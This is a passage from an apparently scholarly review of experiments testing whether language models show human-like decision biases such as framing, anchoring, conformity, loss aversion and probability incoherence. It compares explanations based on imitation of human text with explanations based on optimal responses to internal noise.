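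A test can replace a famous problem with an invented one, for example a flood that threatens 660 villagers, where one plan is certain to save 220. A framing effect learned from textbooks should be weaker on the new problem, while one learned from ordinary writing, or caused by noise or word order, could remain. The new numbers have to be about as easy to work with as the old ones, because harder arithmetic could add calculation noise and so strengthen the effect.

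A model that gambled with gains and played safe with losses, the reverse of the usual human pattern, would be hard to explain as imitation. Noise optimality allows such reversals when the environment rewards them. In simulations by Howes and colleagues, the decoy effect reversed when higher payoffs always came with correspondingly lower probabilities. If developers used reinforcement learning to train a noisy model on gambles like these, noise optimality would predict a reversed decoy effect, while imitation would predict at most that the human effect fades.

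Researchers can also test the explanations by varying what they tell a model about human choices. Yechiam and Tarabeih told some models that most participants in an experiment gave losses more weight than gains, and told others the opposite. They gave the number of participants as either 43 or 10,583. A model that imitates people should shift its choices toward whichever pattern the report describes. A model responding optimally to internal noise might do the same, because the report is a clue to which gambles are good, but it would have reason to give the larger sample more weight.

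### The predictions side by side

| Change | Imitation | Noise optimality | Architectural limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Moves toward the human rate from either side, or below it if the model continues more careful writers | Shrinks as the relevant noise falls | Stays while the design is the same |
| Fine-tuning on coherent choices | Disappears at no cost in accuracy | Returns on new problems, and forcing it out costs reward | May disappear in the trained format and return in others |
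| Reward for checkable results | Fades only where it costs reward | Stays where it earns reward, and can appear without human data | Fades as far as the model can compensate |
| Reward from human raters | Moves toward the raters' bias | Moves toward the raters' bias | Moves toward the raters' bias |
| Added noise, then more training for reward | Does not grow | Grows, if the noise is of the right kind | Does not grow |
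| Invented problems | Weakens if it came from textbooks | Stays if the difficulty is the same | Stays if the order is the same |
| Opposite anomaly | Appears only if the text or character suggests it | Appears if the environment rewards it | Can appear, depending on the order |

A model that copied a policy suited to human noise belongs in the imitation column.

### Results that fit both explanations

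Some results that look informative do little to separate imitation from noise optimality:

- **An anomaly as strong as people's.** Copying would produce it, but Chen and colleagues' agent came to resemble people without any human text.
- **A framing effect that survives training for checkable results.** In the epidemic problem the two programs are equally good, so reward gives no reason to change either answer.
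- **An anomaly that shrinks from above the human level as models grow.** Falling noise predicts this, and so does better prediction of people.
- **An anomaly that disappears when the model writes out its reasoning.** The extra computation may reduce noise, but worked reasoning also resembles the writing of careful people, who make fewer such choices.
- **An anomaly that persists in an invented problem.** This counts against memorized textbook results, but a model could have learned the same tendency from ordinary writing.

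Even if an anomaly shrinks exactly as noise falls, it might be just a regularity in the noise rather than an optimal response. The abstract of *Noise and Bias* mentions this possibility. For example, someone estimating a 2 percent chance has far more room to err upward than downward, so noise alone could make her average estimate too high. To tell the difference, researchers can hold the noise fixed and change which choices earn reward, which should alter the anomaly only if it is an optimal response.

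### How far one result should move a reader

Suppose a researcher finds that a framing effect is half as strong in the larger of two models. She thinks this result would be 80 percent likely if noise optimality were right, allowing for the possibility that the larger model is no less noisy. She thinks it would be 40 percent likely if imitation were right, because the larger model might be continuing more careful writers. These figures are invented, but their ratio shows how strong the evidence is:

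0.8 / 0.4 = 2

By Bayes' rule, the result doubles the odds of noise optimality relative to imitation. A reader who thought the two equally likely should now give noise optimality a probability of 67 percent. A reader who started at 20 percent should move to 33 percent and still favor imitation.

Allowing for a third explanation further weakens the result as evidence for noise optimality. Suppose a reader initially assigns a probability of 40 percent to noise optimality, 40 percent to imitation and 20 percent to a capability limit that larger models overcome. Suppose also that the result is 80 percent likely under noise optimality, 40 percent under imitation and 80 percent under the capability limit. Multiplying each starting probability by its likelihood gives 0.32, 0.16 and 0.16, so noise optimality rises only to 50 percent, while imitation falls to 25 percent and the capability limit rises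 to 25 percent.

Five independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would multiply the odds of noise optimality against imitation by 32. But five papers that give the epidemic problem to the same family of models are not independent. If the larger models in that family recognize the problem and answer it as a careful writer would, all five papers will report the same decline for the same reason, and together they may provide little more evidence than one.

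## Experiments that vary how familiar the test is and what people are said to choose

A model may have been trained on textbooks that contain the epidemic problem, so a replication with the original wording is hard to interpret. Some researchers therefore change how recognizable the test is. Others tell the model what people chose and check whether it makes the same choices.

### Naming the experiment

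Bose, an independent researcher, built PsyAgentBench, a set of tests that varies three things in the prompt. He either named the experiment, for example as a study of anchoring bias, or presented it as a routine task. He used either the textbook problem or an invented one with the same structure, such as a logistics failure in place of the disease. He also gave the model an agreeable personality (warm, cooperative and fond of group harmony), a disagreeable one (skeptical, independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing with others), or none.

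The data cover 41,904 trials at a temperature of 0.7. They include two experiments that did not carry over to language models, which leaves five to analyze. Four of those five ran only on gpt-oss-120B, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download. With no personality in the prompt, its results on four of the experiments were as follows:

| | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named | People |
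|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect (points) | 2 | 62 | 2 | 79 | about 50 |
| Conformity (percent) | 0 | 83 | 0 | 39 | about 37 |
| Anchoring (0 = none, 1 = complete) | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 | about 0.49 |
| Sunk cost effect (points) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | about 35 |

When Bose didn't name the framing experiment, the model took the certain option almost every time, whether the outcomes were gains or losses. When he named it, the model still took the certain option 99 percent of the time for gains in the textbook problem, but only 37.5 percent for losses.

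Naming the experiment doesn't change the two programs or their numbers. If the framing effect came from noise in how the model processes those numbers, adding the name should not raise it from 2 points to 62. Imitation explains the increase more easily, because the model can use the name to identify the kind of text it is continuing.

Of the three routes of imitation, ordinary writing gets the least support here, because it should produce the effect without a label. Recall of the published percentages doesn't fit well either, because it should produce the largest effect on the textbook problem, and the effect was larger on the invented one. Bose suggests the model may have learned a general script for framing experiments, which would fit both versions and still belong to the textbook route. The label could also lead the model to play a participant, which would be the character route, or serve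 as a hint about which answers the researcher wants. Bose proposes testing this with wrong labels, such as calling a conformity task a study of anchoring, but he has not yet done so.

The disagreeable personality reversed the framing effect. When the experiment was named, the effect was −32 points on the textbook problem and −46 on the invented one, so the model was more willing to gamble for gains than to avoid losses. A contrary character might well do the opposite of what an experiment is known to show, though the model would have to know the expected result. Internal noise doesn't explain why one sentence about personality would reverse the effect. But a model told that it is comfortable disagreeing may just be following instructions, so the reversal doesn't show that it has a stable character.

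The two-point effect without a label is weaker evidence of coherence than it looks, because when a model chooses the same option nearly every time, a large change in its underlying scores hardly changes its choices. Suppose it took the certain option 99.9 percent of the time for gains and 98 percent for losses. The gap would be only 1.9 points, but the odds of choosing the certain option would be lower by a factor of 20. Among Tversky and Kahneman's students, those odds fell by a factor of 9.

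### Conformity and sunk costs

The conformity test adapts an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch. Participants say which of several lines matches another in length, after a group of actors have all given the same obviously wrong answer. About a third of people go along with the group. Conformity isn't necessarily incoherent, since other people's answers can be good evidence, but the test shows how much a label can matter.

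gpt-oss-120B never followed the group without the label, but with it the model did so 83 percent of the time on the textbook version. In some answers it stated the right length and then gave the group's answer. It had evidently read the lines correctly in those cases, so noise in reading them can't be why it followed the group.

Bose also ran this experiment on two Llama models, which almost never conformed even with the label. When he added the agreeable personality, the larger model, with 70 billion parameters, conformed 46 percent of the time on the textbook version and 4 percent on an invented version with strings of symbols. Recall of a specific experiment would produce such a drop. Under the same conditions, gpt-oss-120B fell only from 97 to 86 percent, which fits a general script or a character better. The comparison between models is rough because Llama found the symbols harder and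 sometimes made mistakes on them even without a group.

The sunk cost effect is the tendency to continue a project because of money already spent on it. No part of Bose's experiment produced this effect, even though it is famous and he named it in half the trials. So descriptions of an experiment are not always enough to make a model reproduce its result. But the test was easy, because the prompts stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective.

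The fifth experiment asked the model to divide points between members of arbitrary groups. The model refused in 10 to 24 percent of trials when it had no personality, and far less often with either personality. These refusals make any measured favoritism hard to interpret, because the remaining answers come from a different selection of trials in each condition.

The experiment tested one model, with one scenario for each version of the framing problem, so the difference between 62 and 79 points may come from the scenarios themselves rather than from familiarity.

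### Why following an anchor can be sensible

Anchoring followed a different pattern from framing. On general-knowledge questions, the anchor had no effect on gpt-oss-120B's typical answer, with or without the label. On questions about invented quantities, such as figures for made-up commodities, the model more or less repeated the anchor. People usually move about halfway toward an anchor, even when they know something about the subject.

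Copying human behavior should have produced a partial pull on the general-knowledge questions, so this result fits none of the three routes of imitation. The zeros are also some evidence against the claim by Wu and colleagues that an earlier anchor always affects the answer, though a small effect on the model's probabilities could have left its written answer unchanged.

Bose points out that an anchor is the only information the model has about an invented quantity, so using it may be reasonable. In the shrinkage formula, the anchor takes the place of the shop's average price. If its typical error is *t* and that of the model's own knowledge is *s*, the anchor's weight is

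s² / (s² + t²)

The weight is zero when the model's own estimate is exact, because *s* is then zero, and it approaches 1 when the model has no information about the quantity, because *s* is then very large. Bose found both results. If *t* is 10 and *s* is 5, 10 or 20, the weight is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, so partly known facts, which Bose's questions did not include, should show a human-like pull.

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Owusu and Feldman that is relevant to the middle of this range. Confident models resisted anchors even when their own answers were wrong, while unsure models followed anchors even when their own answers were accurate. A model that judged *s* by its own confidence would behave this way.

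A plainly random anchor would be no better than any other guess about an unknown quantity, although repeating it would do no harm either.

Even a perfect fit would not be evidence of internal noise. Information about an invented commodity was never in the prompt or the training data, so the model could not have lost it between input and choice. A better test would use a quantity that the prompt fully determines but that is hard to compute, such as the product of two long numbers. If the anchor's effect grew with the difficulty of the multiplication, the model would be compensating for information lost in its own processing.

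### Framing effects without a label

Other models show large framing effects without a label. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave six models choices about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. They worded each problem both as gains and as losses, so a difference in subject could not be mistaken for a framing effect. GPT-4.1 chose the certain option every time under the gain wording and 38 percent of the time under the loss wording. The gap between the two wordings ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick.

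Chandramouli and Gernand did not name their problems, but the models may still have recognized the pattern. All four problems put 600 units at risk and let the certain option keep 200, as in Tversky and Kahneman's problem, and one was about a disease. They also had every model answer directly, and turned off Gemini's option to think first. They cite a comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues, in which conversational models were sensitive to framing and reasoning models were not. Since gpt-oss-120B reasons before it answers, this difference could explain why Bose found almost no framing effect without the label.

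In other trials, the models could read up to two, three or four cards with details such as each option's cost and timing. If wording matters because it serves as a clue when information is scarce, more information should weaken the framing effect. In all six models, the gap was smaller with two cards than with none. But most of the details counted against the gamble, and a model that takes the certain option nearly every time has little room to show a gap. GPT-4o-mini's results also don't fit the prediction, because its gap was 60 points without cards, 36 with two and 66 with four.

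*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) compared models' recommendations on high-stakes questions when the same probability was given as a chance of gain or of loss. Here too the wording mattered, changing the recommendation in 32 percent of cases. Almost all of these changes were to or from "uncertain", so loss wording mostly made the models more hesitant or turned hesitation into a no. This is quite different from the textbook choice between a certain rescue and a gamble. It fits the ordinary-writing route, since people often write more cautiously about losses, but it also fits a model that treats the wording as a hint about how risky the speaker thinks the option is.

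Knipper and colleagues avoided famous problems by having psychologists write 220 new scenarios covering eight biases. Across 45 models, answers matched the bias in 17.8 to 57.3 percent of cases. The models can't have produced those answers by recalling the original wording, but they could still have been following a learned rule about how people choose.

Wang and Zhang tested the largest collection of models, 82 in all, on a voting game. Anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies unless at least half of the voters choose B. One version of the prompt emphasized the reader's own survival, and the other pointed out that everyone would survive if most people chose B. Models chose B in 4.3 percent of trials with the first wording and 68.8 percent with the second. The shift was much smaller in the DeepSeek family, from 25 to 35 percent.

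This change could be coherent, because the best choice depends on what other voters do. A model might assume that the others are reading the same text, and that a text about everyone surviving will persuade more of them to choose B. For a voter who wants to save other people, B would then be a better choice in the second version than in the first. The epidemic problem has no other voters, so this reasoning can't justify a change there.

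### Telling models what people chose

Yechiam and Tarabeih varied what models read about people. They ran four studies on GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, both from 2024, with hundreds of separate sessions in each study.

The first study used two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchange one for one. Some sessions began with a report that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, and others with the reverse. The model then chose between a certain sum in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability. When the certain sum was 10 in the popular currency, taking it lost nothing and could even be sensible if that currency is easier to spend. When the certain sum was only 5, taking it gave up half of the expected winnings, and the model did so in fewer than half as many sessions.

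In the second study, the report no longer gave a reason to favor either currency. The people in it now preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, as anyone would if the two are worth the same. The models still favored Tenits about as strongly as before. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that models copy choices without working out what they mean. That may be too harsh, because the models were also told that people "tend to treat them differently", which suggests a real preference before the examples begin.

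The other two studies were about loss aversion, which means giving losses more weight than equal gains. It is usually measured by λ, where a λ of 2 means that losing $1 matters as much as winning $2. In the third study, the models decided whether to accept coin flips that could win $6 or lose between $2 and $7. They first read either that most people refused to risk $5 to win $6 or that most people would risk even $6. Qwen's average λ was 1.74 after the cautious report and about 0.94 after the bold one. The corresponding averages for GPT-4o were about 1.24 and 1.07.

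It made almost no difference whether the report covered 43 people or 10,583, which is evidence against the idea that the models respond optimally to noise. If 60 percent of 43 people refuse a bet, the typical sampling error is about 7 points, so the wider population could easily be evenly split. With 10,583 people, the error is about half a point.

The third study also complicates the finding that copying weakens when it is costly. The report affected GPT-4o's choices more when the flip risked $5 to win $6 than when it risked $6 to win $6. Refusing the $5 flip gives up 50 cents on average, while refusing the $6 flip costs nothing. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that GPT-4o was already slightly loss averse, so the $5 flip was the hardest for it to decide. In a follow-up, GPT-4o answered all the flips together, and the report made a difference only when the possible gain and loss were equal.

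In the fourth study, models read the abstract of one of three published reviews of loss aversion before they chose. GPT-4o's loss aversion coefficient (λ) was 1.79 after a review that put people's λ at 1.96, and 1.04 after one that put it at 1.07. Qwen's λ varied much less, at 1.17 and 1.05. When GPT-4o read the full papers instead of the abstracts, its λ was 1.52 and 1.08. The models still adopted loss aversion after reading the review with the highest figure, even though it described loss aversion as a disproportionate tendency.

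But Yechiam and Tarabeih had told the models to answer using only the information provided. A paper about how people bet contains little else that would help someone decide whether to bet. A model that follows the paper may therefore be obeying the instruction as well as it can.

A prompt also differs from training data. Text in a prompt comes just before the question and has little competing with it, whereas a paper in the training data is one of an enormous number of documents, many of which contradict it, and changes the model's parameters only slightly. These studies therefore show only that models can adopt an anomaly described in the prompt, which is a necessary step for the textbook route.

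One result counts against the idea that models become loss averse by reading about loss aversion. In sessions without any paper, GPT-4o's loss-aversion coefficient λ was only 1.09, and Qwen weighted gains slightly more than losses. Both models had presumably trained on a large literature that reports strong loss aversion, so if reading about it were enough, they should have been much more loss averse. Later training may have removed the tendency, which researchers could check by testing the pretrained base models.

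### Rewritten problems and hidden shifts in Jev

A study of a system called Jev shows how much can change when researchers rewrite a familiar problem. Jev takes a description and a list of options and returns a probability for each option, without writing any text (Tang and Zheng, *Typed Decision Models*, 2026). It may not be a language model. TypeSafe, the company that released it in September 2026, describes it as "neither small nor an LLM" and has not published its architecture or training data. *Bongard* (2026) cites an outside analyst who inferred from Jev's responses that it has a decoder-only backbone, the same basic design as most chatbots. Results from Jev are therefore only indirect evidence about language models, but its probabilities are useful because they can reveal changes that don't show up in its choices.

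Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, gave Jev original and edited versions of several classic problems. One problem tested the conjunction error, in which people judge two things more likely to be true together than one of them alone. Asked whether a person is more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and belong to an activist group, Jev was right in all 500 responses to the original. It was wrong in all 500 responses to the edited version and gave the right answer a probability of less than 3 percent.

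Those 500 responses are much weaker evidence than responses to 500 different problems would be, because Jev usually gives the same answer when a question is repeated. Tang and Zheng report a test in which at most 1.33 percent of its decisions changed when the same questions were run again. Imperatrice and colleagues therefore wrote 30 more problems. Jev was always right on eleven, always wrong on nine and mixed on the other ten. Overall, 54 percent of its responses were wrong.

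If Jev had copied what people do in the famous problem, it should have made the error there. It more likely learned the correct answer from text that explains the mistake, without learning the rule behind it. Discussions of an experiment in training text can therefore hide an anomaly as well as create one, and a model's success on a famous problem is weak evidence of how it handles new ones. The wording of a problem can matter too. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites an experiment in which language models made fewer conjunction errors when researchers replaced the suggestive words with meaningless codes.

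On the original framing problem, Jev chose the certain option in every response about gains and 97 percent of responses about losses. The probability it assigned to the gamble changed much more. Loss wording raised it by 34 points on average, a shift in the same direction as people's. On the edited problem, Jev chose the certain option every time, and loss wording lowered the probability it assigned to the gamble by 11 points.

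In the sunk cost test, too, Jev's choices hid a shift. In all 2,000 responses it refused to invest, but mentioning money already spent raised the probability of investing from 1 percent to between 6 and 7 percent in the original problem, and from 0 to about 9 percent in the edited one. Bose recorded only choices in his sunk cost test, so his zeros could hide a similar shift in gpt-oss-120B.

To test anchoring, Imperatrice and colleagues mentioned the sum of two dice before asking Jev for a sentence in a shoplifting case. Jev gave a sentence about 0.3 months longer when the sum was 9 than when it was 3. The difference was about 2.5 months in the experiment they adapted, which tested legal professionals. Jev's shift was small, but it can't be defended on the grounds that anchors can be useful clues, because a dice roll carries no information about a crime.

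### Effects in the opposite direction

Neither explanation easily accounts for the reversed framing effect on Jev's edited problem. If a model copies people, its probabilities should move in the direction people's choices usually do, unless people react to that particular story in the opposite way, and nobody has shown that they do.

Khaw, Li and Woodford's version of noise optimality doesn't allow the reversal either. Suppose a gamble saves everyone with probability *p*, and the certain option saves a fraction *p* of the people. In their model, the gamble seems to save p^(1 − k) times as many people as the certain option and to cause (1 − p)^(1 − k) times as many deaths. Whenever perception is noisy, both figures are below 1, as they are in the epidemic problem. More noise makes the framing effect larger but never reverses it. Jev's two options had the same expected value, so this prediction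 should have held for the edited problem too.

Sensitivity to particular words is a simpler explanation, and with only one edited framing problem, it is hard to rule out.

Reversals also occur in language models. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tested models set up to answer as particular people. The sunk cost effect ran in the opposite direction in every model except DeepSeek V4-Flash, and none of the DeepSeek models showed the framing effect. Of 16 effects found in the human sample, gpt-oss-120B reproduced 6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11, but most of the models reproduced fewer than half. The imitation explanation requires models to predict human choices well, and these results suggest that many of them don't, at least when they answer as particular people.

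Imitation could still explain the reversed sunk cost effect if the models learned from advice instead of behavior. Many texts warn against continuing a project because of money already spent on it, and a model that overapplied this advice might abandon projects because money had been spent on them. An optimal response to internal noise could explain the reversal only if past spending were a sign that a project is bad. That could be true in some environments, for example where people mostly mention past spending when a project is in trouble.

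People usually prefer things to stay as they are, but the evidence on whether models do is also mixed. Jhang cites one study in which 20 models preferred change on average, and another in which models preferred the status quo. The studies used different prompts, so the disagreement may come from wording.

Reversed anchoring seems less common. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) found that higher anchors mostly raised the estimates of six older models. The typical shift was about 7 percentage points, compared with 20 in the wheel-of-fortune experiment, and Llama-2-7b occasionally moved away from the anchor. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), Shahriar, Cai and colleagues had eight models check code for security flaws after reading an earlier verdict that it was safe or vulnerable. Most models moved toward the earlier verdict, but some moved away. An earlier verdict is usually informative,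 so moving toward it can be a good response to uncertainty. Moving away makes sense only if the earlier checker is wrong more often than right, or if a claim that code is safe is itself a reason to suspect the code.

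## Experiments that repeat and reword the same question

Suppose the true chance of rain tomorrow is 20 percent, and a model asked three times answers 30, 42 and 36 percent. The answers scatter by about 6 points around their average of 36 (noise), and that average is 16 points too high (bias). Asking more times would measure the average more precisely but wouldn't move it closer to 20. Repeating the question therefore makes it possible to measure noise and bias separately, which can't be done with a single answer.

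If a model's bias is an optimal response to its internal noise, noisier models should be more biased, by an amount that a formula gives. This is because a chooser who shrinks noisy estimates toward a prior expectation should shrink them more when the noise is greater. If the bias instead comes from human text, its size should depend on the text and not on the model's own noise.

### Sums that should equal zero

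Researchers can detect bias in probability judgments without knowing the true probabilities, because judgments about related events have to fit together. A day is icy or snowy if it is icy, or if it is snowy but not icy. Therefore

P(icy) + P(snowy and not icy) − P(icy or snowy) = 0

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, applied this idea to four older models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2. They asked about 24 pairs of events, half about the weather on a random day in England and half about politics and society, such as Greece leaving the European Union. They put each question in a separate prompt and required the model to reply with only a number. They then combined the answers into eight sums that should all equal zero.

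In earlier experiments on people, sums with as many plus terms as minus terms averaged about zero. Sums with one extra plus term, like the one above, came out too high, and those with two extra were about twice as far off. All four language models showed a similar pattern.

### The Bayesian Sampler

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, explain the human pattern as an optimal correction for thinking of only a few cases. Suppose someone at a village fair wonders how likely she is to knock a coconut off its stand. She remembers or imagines N throws, and the coconut falls in S of them. Reporting S/N would be rash when N is small, since a single successful throw would make her certain of success. She does better to add *b* successes and *b* failures to the count:

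estimate = (S + b) / (N + 2b)

With *b* = 1, one success in one throw gives an estimate of 2/3. Bayes' rule gives the same formula if she starts with a symmetrical prior centered on 50 percent, and a larger *b* means a stronger prior. The formula is also the bicycle buyer's shrinkage formula, with 50 percent as the average and a weight of N/(N + 2b) on the imagined throws.

If her underlying belief is that the coconut falls with probability *p*, then S averages Np, and her average judgment is

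N/(N + 2b) × p + b/(N + 2b)

Every judgment therefore contains the same added amount, b/(N + 2b). In the sum about ice and snow, the parts that depend on *p* cancel because the underlying beliefs obey the laws of probability. The added amount is added twice and subtracted once, so the sum is b/(N + 2b) instead of zero. With b = 1, that is 0.10 for N = 8 and 0.01 for N = 98. The error doubles if a sum has two more plus terms than minus terms, and disappears if it has equal numbers of each.

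The judgments become less coherent but more accurate. If every value of *p* is equally likely beforehand, reporting S/N from eight cases gives a typical error of 14.4 percentage points. Adding one success and one failure to the counts before dividing lowers the error to 12.9 points.

Zhu and Griffiths cite a proof that for every incoherent set of judgments, some coherent set is closer to the truth. This seems to rule out calling any incoherent judgments optimal, but making them coherent requires considering the answers together. For example, someone who gives rain a 30 percent chance and no rain a 60 percent chance could change these to 35 and 65, which would lower her total squared error from 0.85 to 0.845 if it rains and from 0.25 to 0.245 if it doesn't. She can't make this change if she answers one question at a time, imagining new cases for each, and neither can a language model that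 receives each question in a separate prompt.

### Noise without an optimal response

An older account produces the same average judgments without any correction. In the "probability theory plus noise" model of Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, a person estimates a probability by counting remembered episodes, but misreads each one with probability *d*. Some successes count as failures, and some failures count as successes. If the true proportion of successes is *p*, the proportion she counts is on average

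p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d

A sum with an extra plus term is now too high by *d*. Zhu and colleagues show that the two models give the same average judgments for single and combined events whenever d = b/(N + 2b). An error of 0.10 could come from someone who imagines eight cases and corrects optimally, or from someone who misreads a tenth of her memories and doesn't correct for it. Only the first is an example of noise optimality. The second could make her judgments coherent, and more accurate on average, by subtracting *d* and dividing by 1 − 2d.

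Misreading and the Bayesian Sampler make different predictions about conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost on an icy day. Zhu and colleagues tested these predictions with strongly related weather words, for which misreading predicts that certain sums will be zero and the Sampler predicts that they won't. Seven of eight sums differed from zero. The Sampler also best fitted the average judgments of 40 of the 59 participants, and of 52 of 84 in a second experiment. But when Zhu and colleagues also fitted the spread of individual answers and allowed for people imagining 24 or more cases, misreading fitted more people in the second experiment. Zhu and Griffiths didn't ask language models for conditional probabilities, so their sums can't distinguish the two accounts.

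### Scatter in repeated answers

Zhu and Griffiths also repeated every question five times at a temperature of 1. Answers varied most when their average was near 50 percent and least when it was near 0 or 100, so a graph of variance against average is an upside-down U, as it is for people. The Bayesian Sampler predicts this shape, because the variance of its estimates is

N p(1 − p) / (N + 2b)²

Costello and Watts's original version predicts a flat line. In that version a person goes through her whole memory each time, so only the misreadings vary, and they are equally common for every event. A version in which she first draws a fresh sample of memories predicts an upside-down U too.

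Both human-like patterns are weaker evidence than they look. Zhu and Griffiths point out that a model that answered 50 percent to everything would produce the human pattern in the sums, with an error of 0.5 for each extra plus term. The scatter has to be small when the average answer is near 0 or 1, because answers between 0 and 1 with an average of *m* can't have a variance above *m*(1 − *m*). The standard deviation can therefore be at most 14 points when the average is 2 percent, compared with 50 points when the average is 50 percent.

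The sizes of the scatter and the bias provide a stricter test. With b = 1 and N = 8, judgments of an even chance should have a standard deviation of 14 points, and an extra plus term should add 10 points to a sum. With N = 98, these figures should be 5 points and 1 point, so cutting the scatter to about a third should cut the bias to a tenth. The scatter also helps to identify the prior, because b = 0.25 and N = 2 produce the same 10-point bias as b = 1 and N = 8 but twice the scatter. In Zhu and Griffiths's data, the larger model in each family had both less scatter and less bias on average, as predicted, but they do not report whether the sizes also match the prediction.

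### Copying or shared computation

Zhu and Griffiths suggest that training on next-word prediction leads models to something like the Bayesian Sampler. Their argument uses a theorem about data whose order doesn't matter. A good predictor of such data acts as if it infers a hidden cause and then predicts from it. They take the hidden cause to be the probability of the event in the question, and conclude that the model combines evidence about that probability with a prior, as the Sampler does. They acknowledge that the assumption about order may not strictly hold for the tokens that models process.

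The argument that a good predictor uses a prior also leaves out noise, meaning any information the model loses while computing its answer. And a model that predicts text has to infer what number a writer would give, which may differ from the probability of the event. As with other anomalies, a model could copy both the lean toward 50 percent and the scatter in people's answers without any noise of its own.

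Even a model that did shrink its own noisy estimates might take its prior from human writing. To find a realistic prior, Zhu and colleagues used data from an earlier study that had counted phrases such as "doubtful" and "likely" in a large collection of British texts and asked people what probability each phrase meant to them. The best-fitting *b* was 0.27, which means that phrases for probabilities near 0 and 100 percent appeared more often than phrases for middling ones. If a model learned its prior from such texts, its bias would depend on both the texts and its own noise. To separate these two influences, researchers would have to change the noise while keeping the texts the same.

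GPT-5, a newer model, resembles people less. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave it the same task as a large group of people. It broke the rules for combined events in fewer ways than people did. According to Jhang, the violation rates were 18.8 percent for GPT-5 and 58.5 percent for people. Early models that borrow their mathematics from quantum theory fitted GPT-5's pattern better than later versions with added noise did. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite also added up to almost exactly 1. That is weak evidence about noise, however, because pulling both probabilities toward 50 percent by the same fraction leaves their total at 1.

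### Separating rewording noise from persistent incoherence

The most detailed evidence on current models comes from Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, who tested whether their judgments fit together when they have to infer a hidden fact. In one problem, an invented newspaper, the *Vigoum Gazette*, reports that a textile plant will not close. The model sees how accurate the paper's past reports were, along with reports from two other sources. It then estimates the chance that the plant will close, the chance that the *Gazette* is a careful source, and the chance of closure if the *Gazette* is careful or careless. The correct answers satisfy the law of total probability:

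0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

The *Gazette* is careful with probability 0.258, closure then has probability 0.114, and so on. Potash put each question in a separate prompt and compared the model's direct answer with the figure he calculated from its other answers. He measured the gap in log-odds, which is ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability *p*. Near 50 percent, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

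For some problems, Potash asked every question in three wordings: "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". If a model's gaps are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.1, the wording mostly decides the result. If they are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, the model's judgments disagree whatever the wording. To separate these cases, he first calculated the variance of the gap across the three wordings and averaged it over all the problems. The square root of this average, σ, is the rewording noise. Averaging three wordings still leaves a noise variance of σ²/3, so he subtracted that:

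persistent incoherence² = average of (mean gap)² − σ²/3

A model that is noisy but coherent should score about zero on persistent incoherence. The common pull in the table is the average gap between direct and calculated answers, and it is positive if the direct answers tend to be higher.

| Model | Rewording noise | Persistent incoherence (95% interval) | Common pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | −0.01 |
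| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | +0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | +0.01 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | −0.11 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | +0.05 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | −0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | +0.14 |

GLM and Gemini both had an average absolute gap of 0.26, so they would look equally incoherent in a test with one wording. But GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero, so averaging several answers would remove much of its incoherence, while Gemini's were repeatedly close to the same wrong values. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus did best, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. The intervals are wide because these estimates come from only 57 problems.

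### Are noisier models more biased?

Across the seven models, the correlation between rewording noise and persistent incoherence is about 0.56. Noise optimality predicts a positive correlation, but with only seven models, one this strong would arise by chance about one time in five. DeepSeek and Opus fit the prediction badly. They had similar rewording noise, but persistent incoherence made up 44 percent of the variance in DeepSeek's gaps, the largest share of any model, while Potash could detect none in Opus.

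Comparing different problems within one model avoids differences between developers. Some problems stated every probability, while others used words such as "usually". The vaguer wording raised rewording noise in six of the seven models. In Gemini, persistent incoherence also rose, from 0.09 to 0.35, and GLM and GPT-6.1 Sol showed smaller increases in both measures. But in Haiku, rewording noise rose from 0.37 to 0.77 while persistent incoherence barely changed, from 0.34 to 0.35. In DeepSeek, persistent incoherence fell from 0.36 to 0.19 even though rewording noise rose slightly. These changes are uncertain because there were so few problems of each kind.

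For every model except GLM, the pull common to all problems accounted for at most a sixth of the squared persistent incoherence, and the rest varied from problem to problem. This variation does not rule out shrinkage toward a shared prior, because such shrinkage would not push every gap the same way. In the textile problem, shrinking all the answers toward 50 percent makes the direct answer too high, but it would make the direct answer too low in a problem where the less likely kind of source made closure more likely. The effect is also small, since no amount of shrinkage toward 50 percent produces a gap above about 0.07 in the textile problem.

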